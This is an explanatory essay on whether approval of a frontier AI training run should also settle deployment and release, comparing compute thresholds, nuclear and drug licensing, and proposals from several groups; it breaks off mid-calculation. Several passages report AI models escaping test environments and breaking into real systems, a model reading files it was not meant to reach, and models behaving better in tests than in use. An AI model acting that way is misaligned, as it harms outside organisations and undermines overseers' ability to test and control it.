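# Whether approval of a frontier AI training run should also cover deployment and release

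## What a training approval would permit, and what happens to a model afterwards

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. It uses thousands of specialised chips, and its output is a file of numbers called the model's weights. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. Several proposals for governing AI would require developers to get permission from a national or international public body before starting such a run. This permission is a training approval, and its formal version is a training licence.

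The proposals differ on how much a training approval should permit. A developer with a finished model can let only its own staff use it, sell access to it, let customers retrain it or publish the weights. All four are forms of deployment, meaning putting a model to use. The last three are also forms of release, meaning making the model available to people outside the developer. A public body might require a separate approval for release, let its approval of the training run cover release too, or not regulate release. The choice is difficult because the body rules on the run before the model exists, and most of the benefits and harms people expect from the model come later.

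### Which runs would need approval

Laws and proposals usually pick out the largest runs by a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. The unit is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or one multiplication. A common rule of thumb estimates the total for a language model from two numbers that the developer chooses in advance: the count of parameters (the individual weights) and the count of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training data. Take an imagined model with one trillion parameters and 20 trillion tokens:

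training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens = 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26

The six is the approximate number of operations the chips perform per parameter for each token. They use about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how the parameter should change. If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count.

European Union law presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses "systemic risk", according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The imagined run uses twelve times that much compute. It is only 20% above the 10^26 FLOP threshold in California's frontier AI act, according to the National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). The developer could fall below California's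 threshold by training on 16 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion.

Compute is attractive to regulators because developers must reserve chips before training starts and can therefore estimate the total they will use. The European Commission expects developers to make this estimate and to notify it within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. It concedes that compute is an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper by researchers from universities, policy institutes and AI companies, suggested 10^26 FLOP as an initial threshold and recommended that later definitions also cover data quality and better algorithms.

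The threshold can select the training runs that need review, but it also has a limit: it doesn't help decide what should happen to the models afterwards. The imagined run measures 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP whether the developer keeps the weights private or publishes them.

### From application to retirement

If the public body approves the run, the developer can start the main training, in which the model's weights begin as random numbers and gradually take on its abilities. This often happens in a data centre that belongs to a cloud company, not the developer. As the weights gain abilities, theft becomes a risk. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, an article for the legal publication Lawfare, gives the example of a competing country stealing a frontier model from an insecure computing cluster. A developer can halt a run and delete its own copies of the weights, but it cannot recall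 stolen copies. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, a memo from a workshop of experts at Oxford, therefore want the weights protected against theft as soon as development begins. They also want the developer to test the model at checkpoints during the run, to see whether the forecasts made beforehand were about right.

After the main training run comes post-training, in which the developer shapes the model's behaviour, teaches it to refuse dangerous requests and often adds skills. The same people hold the weights as before, and the developer can return to an earlier copy if it dislikes the result. But the model may no longer match the one described in the application. Caputo and colleagues think a model's abilities can be predicted reasonably well before training from its compute, data and design, except for reasoning models, whose maximum ability is harder to foresee.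 A regulator that approved the run based on a forecast may have approved a weaker model than the one the developer ends up with. The European Commission treats anything the developer does to a model after the main run starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a developer cannot get around its rules by claiming that further training created a "new" model.

Evaluation can harm outsiders, even though the weights normally stay in-house and the developer can end a test at any time. The developer, sometimes with outside testers, measures what the model can do. Testing its hacking ability means letting it hack something, and if it breaks into a real system, ending the test does not undo the intrusion. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and compromised the production systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Anthropic then found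 that its own models had broken into three organisations during tests, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026).

In internal deployment, the developer's own staff use the model, for example to write code or do research. No weights leave the company. The new risk is that the model acts on real systems, possibly including those that store its weights and train its successors. The developer can switch the model off, but finding and removing the code it has written is harder. Anderljung and colleagues noted in 2023 that internal use blurs the line between development and deployment. They added that some models might never go on sale, because a developer could use one to create intellectual property and sell that instead. Existing rules cover some internal use. Under the European Commission's *General FAQ*, internal use counts as placing a model on the market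 if it is essential to a product or service for others, or affects people's rights. California requires large developers to send the state a summary of the risks from internal use every three months.

With limited access, selected outsiders send requests to the model over the internet and receive answers, while the weights stay on machines that the developer owns or rents. In April 2026, Anthropic gave this kind of access to its Mythos model, which it judged too dangerous for the public, to a few dozen security vendors, technology companies and the US government, according to Mondaq's *License To Model* (2026). General service gives the same kind of access to anyone with an account, so many more people try to get around the safeguards and many more discover abilities that nobody tested for. For example, Anderljung and colleagues note that users markedly improved language models' performance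 just by asking them to reason step by step. Some customers may also practise distillation, which means training another model on the answers so that it acquires some of the same abilities.

A developer can close a service quickly. Mondaq reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave Anthropic 90 minutes to shut foreign nationals out of Fable 5, a public version of Mythos with added safeguards, and Anthropic disabled access to the most powerful version. After a service closes, users still have any text, code or distilled models they have already taken from it.

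Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model for a particular purpose. When a developer offers it as a service, the customer supplies data, the developer trains an altered copy on its own machines, and the customer uses that copy over the same connection as the original. The copy may comply with some requests that the original refused during evaluation, or have gained a skill that the evaluators never measured. The developer still holds every copy and can delete them all.

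Open-weight release ends that control. Anyone can download the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model on their own or rented chips, and in practice nobody can reverse the release. Weights shared only with selected users can also leak. Anderljung and colleagues record that Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that within a week users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. They still regard open models as an important public good, because such models make AI cheaper to use and easier for outsiders to study. But they would hold back frontier models with potentially dangerous abilities until developers can show that safe deployment is feasible.

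Developers keep updating their models after release, and holders of published weights fine-tune them, merge them with others or connect the models to new tools. New tools can raise a model's abilities without any change to its weights. For this reason, Caputo and colleagues would have regulators and companies work out when to retest released models. A licensing law would also need to define when an altered model stops being the approved one. The European Commission treats an outside modifier as a provider in its own right only if the modification uses more than one third of the original training compute. For the imagined model, that threshold is 4 × 10^25 FLOP, four times the amount that brings a new model under the systemic-risk rules. Very few modifiers would use close to that much compute, but small changes can still matter. In 2023, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on fine-tuning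 LLaMA into an imperfect imitation of ChatGPT.

When a developer withdraws a model, it closes the service. Unless it also deletes the stored weights, a thief can still take them and the developer can still restart the model. Any published copies of the weights stay in use.

### Deciding, attaching conditions or staying silent

The body that approves the run can handle each of these later steps in three ways. It can decide on the step when it approves the run, for example by permitting a paid service and forbidding publication of the weights. The developer then knows what it will be allowed to do before it spends the money on training, but the regulator has committed itself based on a forecast.

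The approval can set conditions for release. For example, it may let the developer release the model if evaluations find no ability above a stated level, or if the developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a stated activity is safe enough in a stated setting. The effect of a condition depends largely on who judges whether the developer has met it. If the developer judges, it already has permission to release the model, with some duties attached. If the regulator must sign off, the condition amounts to a second approval.

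An approval can also omit any mention of a later step, which does not make that step lawful or unlawful. If another law governs release, the developer has to satisfy that law. If none does, approval of the run works in practice as approval of everything after it. A regulator can also treat different steps in different ways. Internal deployment is probably the easiest step to omit by accident, because a drafter thinking about customers may never consider the developer's own staff.

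Smith describes three legal designs that match these choices. In the first, the state grants one licence before development starts, and the developer keeps it only by meeting requirements throughout training and deployment. This is less rigid than deciding every later step in advance, because the state can require new evidence as the model changes. In the second, the state issues a separate licence for each stage. In Smith's example, Microsoft holds a licence for its data centre, and OpenAI applies for one to train a model there and later for another to deploy it. In the third, only deployment needs a licence, which the state would refuse to a developer that had not trained its model safely.

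Smith wants requirements at the hardware, training and deployment stages in some form, but he does not say which option is best. His argument makes a deployment-only licence look weakest. Refusing the licence would come too late if someone had stolen the weights during training, and a developer that keeps its model in-house might never need to apply.

In an early statement of the idea, Anderljung and colleagues suggested in 2023 that governments could require a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and potentially to develop one. They treated deployment as the usual case and compared it with medicines, which a company may sell only after proper testing. They argued that a development licence could complement a deployment licence because models might be stolen before deployment, used internally or never intended for wide release, and because regulators would see the technology earlier.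 Its requirements would be modest, such as security against theft, a risk assessment before each new run and a register of incidents, and none of these would settle the terms of release. One precedent they cited is the American certificate for experimental aircraft, which allows testing under special restrictions. They also noted that a state could license the company instead of the activity. They thought licensing was warranted only for the highest-risk AI and warned that it could overburden developers of 2023's models.

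### Where matters stand in late 2026

As of early December 2026, no training licence of this kind appears to be in force anywhere. The United States has a voluntary scheme under which developers may give the government up to 30 days' access to a model before other trusted partners receive it, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* (2026). The order disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement", as quoted in Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026). The European Union imposes duties on developers without requiring prior permission. Two companion bills in the US Congress would pause development above 10^25 operations until a federal review process exists; both are in committee, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2026).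 Australia's government announced in November that it would legislate mandatory duties for frontier developers, but it has published no draft, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

### Four positions

Supporters of a single approval want the public body to set the terms of deployment before the run begins, so that no developer builds a model whose uses that body has not accepted. Supporters of separate approvals want it to license the run first and decide on release later, when the finished model can be tested. A more limited international proposal would give a global body control over training only and leave deployment to national governments. Supporters of regulating release alone would let developers train what they like, and regulators would step in when a model is about to reach other people.

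## The case for one approval that settles deployment in advance

A developer applying for a single approval would describe the training run and commit to a plan for deploying the model. For the imagined model of one trillion parameters, the plan would cover who will use the model, which safeguards will apply, whether customers may fine-tune it, and whether the developer will publish the weights. The run could start only if the public body accepted the plan, and the developer could then carry out the plan without asking again.

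Few people, if any, argue that a single approval should settle deployment entirely in advance. The published proposals that come closest all keep some check on the finished model. The reasons for committing early still matter because weaker designs rely on them too.

### Why commit before training

Refusing a finished model is harder than refusing a plan. By the time a developer asks to release the model, it has spent the training money, and the officials who approved the run would rather not see it wasted. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024), a proposal for approving frontier models that borrows from aircraft certification, puts the cost of training the most capable models at over $100 million. It cites a trend that would raise the cost of a single model to $1 billion by 2027.

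American judges argued about the same pressure in 1961. The Atomic Energy Commission, then the nuclear regulator, had let a company start building a reactor before establishing that it would be safe to operate, expecting research to settle the matter in time. Unions challenged the permit, and the D.C. Circuit, in *International Union of E., R. & M. Wkrs. v. United States*, held that the commission had to make its safety finding when it authorised construction. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Power Reactor Co. v. Electricians*. Under its reading of the statute, a company gets a permit, builds the reactor and then applies to operate it, and the commission must find the reactor safe before approving operation. The dissenting opinion warned that once a company has invested millions, "the momentum is on the side of the applicant". The D.C. Circuit's rule is close to what supporters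 of a single approval want for AI. The Supreme Court rejected that rule because of how it read one statute, and did not decide whether the pressure exists.

The evidence from AI is mixed. Anthropic resisted the pressure to release Mythos for a while, but a public version was available by June. However, the Commerce Department's order to restrict that version suggests that a government can act against a finished model when it wants to.

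Investors also want an early answer, because a company that spends $1 billion on a run needs to know whether it may sell access to the result. Under a single approval, its backers could read the list of permitted uses before they committed funds. The list helps them only if the regulator keeps to it, so any certainty they gain limits the regulator's freedom to change its mind.

Some plans are bad enough to refuse without seeing the model. If a developer plans to publish the weights of a model that it expects to be very good at designing pathogens, the public body can refuse based on that forecast. Refusing before training also prevents anyone from stealing the model before release, a danger that led Anderljung and colleagues to suggest development licences. Approving a plan takes more evidence, because the body has to believe that the model will be safe in the planned use, including in ways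 that the forecast missed. The argument is therefore much stronger for refusing plans before training than for approving them then.

A written commitment also gives officials something to enforce. If the licence permits internal use for ordinary software work and the developer uses the model to help train its successor, the developer has broken the licence, and officials don't have to prove that the new use is dangerous. They do have to find out about it, and Salvador lists unsanctioned deployment, for example inside the company, as one of five major challenges for an approval scheme. He also recommends stronger legal protection for whistleblowers.

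### How close the published proposals come

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a paper on American constitutional law, states the idea most clearly. It examines which lawsuits a licensing scheme for AI models would face and how lawmakers could prepare for them. According to the paper, such a scheme would require developers to make a safety case for a model's release before they begin developing it.

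But they don't propose a single decision. Their scheme puts separate gates on training, publishing the weights and selling access over the internet. One of their precedents is the nuclear regulator's requirement for both a construction permit and an operating licence. These passages probably mean that the developer makes an early safety case, which is tested at the later gates. Mark and Scher call licensing a sound policy but add that the paper does not specifically endorse giving it priority.

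A single approval would promise deployment before training, and Mark and Scher's legal analysis helps to predict how far courts would uphold that promise. The constitutional guarantee of due process requires the US government to follow fair procedures before it takes away something to which a person has a legitimate claim. In *Board of Regents v. Roth* (1972), the Supreme Court held that a professor on a one-year contract had no such claim to a second year, because his contract did not promise one. Mark and Scher conclude that a licensing law must spell out what a developer may expect before, during and after approval. They doubt that courts would recognise a claim to a model that does not exist yet, but they warn that a developer that spends money before training could have grounds to argue for one.

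A single approval would strengthen a developer's legal claim to keep its permission to deploy. The regulator would have agreed to specific uses in the licence, so a developer that had trained a model in reliance on it could demand a hearing before the regulator withdrew permission. Courts have let officials act without a full hearing when the danger was imminent, as in the seizure of diseased food, and Mark and Scher expect them to do the same for a dangerous model. They leave open whether the government would owe the developer compensation. To keep developers from holding such claims indefinitely, they suggest licences that lapse unless renewed on time.

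Setting release criteria before training would help the government defend a licence requirement against a free speech challenge. Mark and Scher think that the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not weights, which are instructions to a machine. If a court did treat release as speech, a licence requirement would be a prior restraint, a rule that requires permission before speaking. Courts can accept such a rule if the agency applies clear standards, decides promptly and carries the burden of justifying a refusal, and if its decisions can be challenged in court. The standards would be clearer if the agency and the developer settled the criteria before training. The agency would still need the power to license models, which Mark and Scher say only Congress can grant.

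Salvador would set the terms of deployment a little later. The regulator would authorise training after seeing the developer's timeline, its security measures and its estimates of how the model's abilities will grow. During the run, the regulator would list the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The developer would therefore start training without knowing all the requirements but learn them before the model is finished. It would run the experiments after training, and if the model passed, the regulator would issue a deployment card with the conditions of use.

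In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues (2024) ask for less than an approval that settles deployment in advance. They advise developers to sketch a safety case when they plan a training run and to keep updating it after deployment. This makes a developer think early about how it will use the model, without binding it to the first sketch.

### One licence for a reactor instead of two

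Nuclear power is the closest precedent, because American law allows both one-step and two-step approval. Under the federal nuclear regulations in 10 CFR Part 50, a company needs a construction permit and later an operating licence. Reuters Events reports in *US one-step license gains rely on comprehensive build plan* that the regulator issued the permit on a preliminary design and did not fully resolve safety issues until the end. A company could therefore spend years building a plant before knowing whether it would be allowed to run it.

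Something like this happened at Shoreham, on Long Island in New York. The Long Island Lighting Company received a construction permit in 1973 and finished the plant in the mid-1980s, at a cost of more than $5 billion. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, federal rules required more thorough evacuation planning. Suffolk County decided it could not evacuate the area safely and refused to take part in the planning. The regulator granted a full-power licence in April 1989, but by then the company had agreed with New York State to close the plant, which never operated commercially. The 1961 dissent fits this story only in part, because the regulator approved the finished plant and the county and the state stopped it.

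In the same month, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over reactor licensing, added Part 52 as an alternative to the two-step process. It said in the Federal Register that it aimed to standardize plant designs and resolve safety and environmental issues early. Critics accused it of promoting the industry and shutting local governments and citizens out of licensing. Others told it that the old process was why the country had lost nuclear power as an option. The NRC's *10 CFR Part 52 Construction Lessons-Learned Report* (2024) says that Part 52 was also meant to end unnecessary delays in starting plants that companies had already built.

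The NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Power Plant Licensing Process* explains that Part 52 allows a combined licence, which provides a construction permit and an operating licence with conditions. The company can base its application on a reactor design that the NRC has already certified. The licence lists inspections, tests and analyses for the company to perform, each with acceptance criteria for the finished plant. During construction, the company reports each completed item. NRC staff review every report and inspect a sample of the work. After the last report, the NRC must still find that the plant meets the criteria before the company may operate it.

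The combined licence keeps a check at the end, but a narrower one. Under Part 50 the NRC decides after construction whether the plant is safe enough to operate, while under Part 52 it decides whether the company has built what the licence describes. Objectors face a similar limit. According to an NRC paper on the 1989 rule, they could get a hearing after construction only if they had initial evidence that the plant had missed a criterion. Anyone who thought the criteria themselves were too weak had to use a separate petition procedure.

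### What happened at Vogtle

Vogtle 3 in Georgia was the first reactor cleared to operate under a combined licence, according to POWER's *Vogtle 3 Gets NRC's Approval to Begin Operation in Significant Regulatory Milestone*. Roberts records in *Lessons Learned from Part 52 Implementation* that the NRC issued the licence in February 2012 with 875 sets of tests and criteria for that unit. The company reported the last of them complete on 29 July 2022, and the NRC cleared the reactor to operate five days later. For its twin, Vogtle 4, the same step took eight days in July 2023.

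The NRC counts this as a success. It is judging its own work, but the dates support its view, because the final check no longer held up a finished plant. The check was quick partly because inspectors had started early. Roberts notes that they had spent 143,000 hours on the two units by mid-2022.

The combined licence did not make the projects predictable in other ways. Vogtle 3 took ten and a half years to go from licence to permission to operate, and Westinghouse, which designed the reactors, went bankrupt during that time. In South Carolina, another company cancelled two reactors of the same design at its V.C. Summer site, even though the NRC had already approved them under the same process.

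The Vogtle licences also changed after the NRC issued them. By August 2023 the NRC had finished reviewing 195 requests for amendments, about one every three weeks since 2012. Some of these amendments cut the list for Vogtle 3 from 875 items to 398 by deleting or merging items. The average review took 164 days in 2013 and 250 days in 2016, before managers set targets and timeliness improved. Some requests were trivial, such as edits to a bibliography in a document that the company could not change without permission. Others were urgent. After loading fuel into Vogtle 3, the company found leaks and vibrations, and it needed fast-track amendments to repair them without delaying the start. The limits that prevented the repairs were meant for a reactor that had been running at full power, but this one had not yet started a chain reaction.

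### Where a model differs from a reactor

All these amendments concerned a machine whose purpose and basic behaviour everyone understood in advance. Reactor builders work to an approved design, and an inspector can compare the pipes with the drawings. A training run also has a design, made up of its data, compute and architecture, but nobody can tell from it everything the model will be able to do. Salvador points to abilities, such as difficult mathematics, that appeared abruptly in larger models. Caputo and colleagues are more optimistic about forecasts, except for reasoning models. But even a good forecast covers only the abilities that someone thought to ask about.

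Reactors can have this problem too. The evacuation rules that held up the Shoreham nuclear plant were adopted after an accident in 1979, six years after the plant received its construction permit. A combined licence issued in 1973 could have settled only the issues known at the time.

Acceptance criteria for a model are also harder to write. At Vogtle, engineers could use published welding codes and fixed requirements for earthquake resistance. Even so, the NRC reports that it and the company sometimes understood a criterion differently, and both lost time as a result. A criterion for a model might be that it gives no useful help with building a biological weapon. Testers would have to agree on what counts as useful and on how hard to try to get around the safeguards. If they found nothing, they would still need to judge whether the model lacks the ability or they failed to find the right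 request. Salvador counts both the list of requirements and the experiments to show they are met among his five challenges.

A 180-day review is short compared with a ten-year construction project, but a frontier model may have better competitors by the time the review ends.

The analogy works best when a design is repeated. Much of the value of Part 52 comes from standard designs, and experience carries over from one unit to the next. A major round of tests before operation took 94 days on Vogtle 3 and 42 on Vogtle 4, according to Reuters Events' *Vogtle's troubles bring US nuclear challenge into focus*. A developer that retrains a familiar model on newer data could similarly reuse earlier criteria. But the combined licence fits frontier runs worst because they are usually the first of their kind, and these are the runs for which training approval matters most.

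### A licence that the developer can amend

A softer version of the single approval allows amendments, as nuclear licensing does. The licence sets the permitted uses before training, and the developer needs an amendment before departing from them. For the imagined model, the licence might permit internal software work and a paid service with stated safeguards, but forbid customer fine-tuning and publication of the weights. If the developer later wanted to offer fine-tuning, it would apply for an amendment and submit test results from the finished model. The paid service could continue in the meantime.

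A licence that approves deployment in advance has to sort later changes by importance, or the regulator will spend its time on trivial ones, such as edits to bibliographies. At the Vogtle nuclear plant, the company could alter many design details without the regulator's approval, unless the change also affected more important terms. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission now thinks that the certified design put too much in a category that always required a licence amendment. An AI licence could let the developer decide prices and the look of the service, but require approval for a new group of users or weaker safeguards.

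Amending a licence can be fairly quick. The NRC developed an expedited process for simple cases and completed two in 46 and 63 days. It believes 35 days is possible, including 30 for public comment. Changing the general rules for every developer would usually take longer. In the federal procedure that Mark and Scher describe, a first review by the White House budget office can take 90 days, public comment normally takes 30 to 60, and a final review can take another 90. They want Congress to exempt AI licensing from much of this. Without an exemption, a regulator could respond to one surprising model faster by amending its licence than by rewriting the rules.

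The softened version answers the objection that a single approval commits everyone to a forecast. The developer can ask to add uses it did not foresee, and the regulator sees real test results before allowing them. Investors still know from the start which uses the licence permits.

Unwelcome surprises are harder to deal with, because the amendment process starts only when a developer wants to change something. Suppose that post-training leaves the imagined model far better at hacking than the application predicted, but the developer still wants to sell exactly the service in its licence, so it has nothing to amend. To cover this case, the licence would have to treat abilities above the forecast as a departure from its terms and suspend permission to sell until the regulator has reviewed the model again. The developer would then need a second decision before release, and if forecasts often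 fail, the softened version becomes hard to tell apart from separate approvals.

The pressure to release also returns when a developer applies for an amendment, since it usually has a finished model by then. At Vogtle, the NRC approved most amendments by the date the company requested. The requests may simply have been sound and the NRC may have managed them well, but a regulator giving in to pressure could have produced the same record. A licence can at least keep the original limits in force until the regulator agrees to change them.

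## The case for separate approvals of training and release

Supporters of separate approvals would routinely require a second decision, not only for models that exceed their forecast. Under their designs, a training licence lets the developer carry out the run, store the weights and test the model, but not deploy it. The developer has to apply again to release the model.

The argument for separate approvals is that officials can know different things before and after training. Before the run, they can examine the developer's security, record and forecasts, and decide whether the developer can be trusted to hold such a model. After the run, testers can look for abilities that nobody forecast, and officials can judge the safeguards and the intended users. Belfield (2024) observes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that people often learn what a model can do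 only after training, or even deployment.

### How the proposals divide the decisions

Belfield expects governments to build such a regime gradually. At first, developers would only notify the government of a planned frontier run. Later they would submit a risk assessment covering the model's expected abilities, their own security and their testing plans. Eventually regulators might have to approve each run, as they already do for rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments. Oversight of release would develop similarly. Developers would first share their own test results, and regulators could later use independent tests to decide on deployment.

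The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, proposes separate requirements for training and deployment in *Safety Standards Delivering Controllable and Beneficial AI Tools* (2025). The requirements get stricter as a system has more of three traits to a high degree: autonomy, generality and intelligence. Training or deploying a system that uses more than 10^27 FLOP of training compute would be illegal until governments agreed internationally to lift the cap.

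*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from the campaign group ControlAI, proposes three licences: one for training, one for operating large data centres and one for building applications on a licensed model. PauseAI (2024), which campaigns for a halt to the largest training runs, wants one international agency to approve both training runs and deployments.

| Design | Stage | Trigger | What needs approval | Who approves |
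|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | Training | High autonomy, generality and intelligence | Safety and security plan | National authority over the developer |
| | Deployment | Two of the three traits | Assessment showing that the risk of major harm is below a set level | National authorities wherever people can use the system |
| | Deployment | All three traits | Formal proof that the system meets its specifications | The same authorities |
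| ControlAI | Training | 10^25 FLOP | Plan for reducing risks, with shutdown procedures | National regulator |
| | Data centre operation | 10^17 FLOP per second | Hardware tracking and customer checks | National regulator |
| | Building an application | Use of a licensed model | The application; automatic without a significant capability upgrade | National regulator |
| PauseAI | Training | A set size, such as 1 billion parameters | The run; above GPT-4's level, only with guaranteed safety | International agency |
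| | Deployment | Intention to deploy | The model, if testers find no dangerous capabilities | International agency |
| Belfield | Training | About 10^26 FLOP | Risk assessment of the run | National regulator |
| | Release | Potentially high-risk frontier model | The model and its safeguards | National regulator |

The imagined run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP would need a training licence from the regulator ControlAI proposes. It would also need pre-approval under Belfield's proposed regime once that regime matured. The agency PauseAI proposes would allow the run only if the developer could guarantee safety, because it uses twelve times the compute at which PauseAI counts a model as more powerful than GPT-4.

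Under the Future of Life Institute's tiers, whether a training run needs approval depends on traits that nobody can measure before training. The institute put OpenAI's o3 model in the tier for models with two of the three traits. The developer of such a model would only have to register the training run, but would need approval for release in every country where people could use the model. If the developer also expected high autonomy, the third trait, it would need approval of its plan before training. A developer that guessed wrong could therefore finish a run that should have had approval. A 2023 version of the institute's proposal reduced this problem by also requiring pre-approval for any run above 10^26 FLOP, whatever the model's expected abilities.

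ControlAI's application licence covers people who build on a licensed model. The brief mentions no separate licence for the original developer's first release. But it calls for licensing to keep models safe before, during and after development, so the training licence may be meant to cover release too. That would make the design closer to a single approval with conditions. In ControlAI's British version, the AI Security Institute would become the regulator, and a board could order it to shut down a model.

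*AI Regulation*, Avin's flowchart for national rules, divides the process more finely. The developer seeks permission to train a high-risk model, trains a small version first and sends checkpoints to outside evaluators as it scales up. Before deployment, experts try to provoke harmful behaviour and the public gives its view of the benefits and risks. The developer stops if the risks outweigh the benefits. Otherwise it gets a few years of exclusive use, an idea Avin takes from drug patents, after which a further audit determines whether anyone may publish the model. Avin's scheme separates a first release from publication of the weights, while most of the other designs refer only to deployment.

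### One training run, several products

On 1 September 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes them as two configurations "sharing identical model weights". Fable 5.1 is for general use, with safeguards that block some tasks in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 relaxes some of those safeguards for people and organisations that Anthropic has vetted. According to the technology news site tbreak, only a set of US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 at launch. Anthropic also uses Mythos 5.1 in Claude Security, which scans code for weaknesses and is available to all Enterprise customers.

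Anthropic had split an earlier model the same way in June. Fable 5 passed questions on some topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that these included certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation.

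Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 carry different risks although they come from the same training run. A criminal with access to Mythos 5.1 could get help that Fable 5.1 is designed to block. Both have the same training compute, data and weights, so an approval decision based on those facts alone would have to be the same for both. A release approval could cover a particular combination of weights, safeguards and users, and the developer would need a new approval to change it.

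Both products would probably fail PauseAI's test, which is whether the model has dangerous capabilities, because the weights have them in either configuration. The test is stricter than it may look because it doesn't count safeguards in a developer's favor, but this also protects against safeguards failing. Fable 5.1 is less risky only while its safeguards hold, and someone who stole the weights could run the model without them.

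ControlAI's automatic approval has the opposite weakness. Lifting Fable's safeguards would add nothing to the underlying model's abilities, but customers could do much more with it. Automatic approval would work only if the regulator measured a capability upgrade by what customers can do with the application.

The system card also shows what a regulator can learn by waiting until the model is trained. Anthropic judged that the finished model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a weakness in its test environment to read files it was not supposed to reach, an incident Anthropic rated as low in severity.

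Some of the new information concerned earlier models. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in hacking tests. Those incidents came to light in July. The new model's knowledge runs to June, so its main training probably started before July, and a regulator approving the run could not have taken the incidents into account.

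Anthropic ran most of these tests itself, so they are weaker evidence than an independent review would produce. A single approval could also have listed a restricted and an unrestricted product before training, but the details would have been hard to settle that early. For example, Fable 5.1 is allowed to search source code for weaknesses at every level of access, even though Anthropic considers it better at hacking than Fable 5. A regulator would want to see the finished model before agreeing to that.

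### Permission to test and permission to sell

Drug regulation separates permission to test a product on people from permission to sell it. In *An FDA for AI?*, Carpenter and Ezell (2024) examine whether the methods of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would suit frontier models. They call the FDA's method approval regulation. The regulator requires a company to test its product, then uses the results to decide whether the company may go on to the next step.

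In the United States, permission to test a new drug in people does not guarantee permission to sell it. A company first tests the molecule on animals, then needs Investigational New Drug status to study it in people. Phase I trials look for basic toxicity in people without the disease, and Phases II and III examine safety and effectiveness in patients. The company then submits a large file of trial results and manufacturing data, and the regulator decides whether it may market the drug.

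American law reached this arrangement in steps. Vaccines have needed a form of prior approval since 1902. A 1906 act let the government inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but not block their sale beforehand. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and since 1962 the law has also required proof that a drug works.

The FDA precedent supports a separate release decision better than it supports a training licence. The FDA's first permission controls when people are exposed to a molecule that already exists, so the closest equivalent for a model is probably limited access for selected users. But Carpenter and Ezell give a reason to intervene earlier with AI, which is that thieves can take a model's weights, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf with little danger that anyone will seize and use it. They ask whether large training runs, later modifications and data centres should need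 approval too, but they don't settle the question.

They also give several reasons why drug-style approval fits frontier AI poorly. The FDA can combine the experience of thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule, whereas models keep changing after release, so test results for one version may not apply to the next. Companies other than the one that trained a model may also deploy it, and they may lack the expertise and inside information to test it properly.

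The possible harms are also harder to measure. Drug reviewers know that many medicines strain the liver, and they have established ways to estimate the risk. With AI, people may be able to list the possible harms but not assign probabilities to them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Carpenter and Ezell think that even the list may be incomplete. They compare expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour with the stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis, which did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better in tests than in use.

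Regulators would also have trouble checking compliance. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, but no comparable workforce exists for AI developers, which often keep details of their models secret. If training becomes cheaper, small laboratories could build powerful models without anyone noticing, and developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement one of the two greatest obstacles, along with the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk, which is perhaps the more important.

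Some replies come from Carpenter and Ezell's own paper. The largest runs use so much computing power that data-centre operators can notice them, and high costs may keep the number of developers small enough to supervise. Methods of testing drugs improved alongside drug regulation over most of a century, and they expect regulators to learn about AI from lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports. But they admit that learning by experience has a serious flaw if the worst harms happen early and are irreversible. They also stress that they have not shown drug-style approval to be impossible.

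Most of their objections favour separate approvals over a single one. If testers can't list all of a model's dangers while examining it, forecasters are unlikely to do better before it exists. The doubts about measurement and enforcement are mainly reasons to question approval of any kind. The problem of defining the product does count specifically against separate approvals, because each new combination of safeguards and users could require another review.

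### What a second review is worth

An example with invented numbers shows how much a second decision could add. Suppose that a run costs $1 billion and that releasing the model brings benefits of $5 billion. One model in ten is dangerous and would cause $40 billion of harm if released, but nobody can tell which one before training. If the regulator approves release in advance, the expected value of a run, in billions of dollars, is:

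−1 + 5 − (0.1 × 40) = 0

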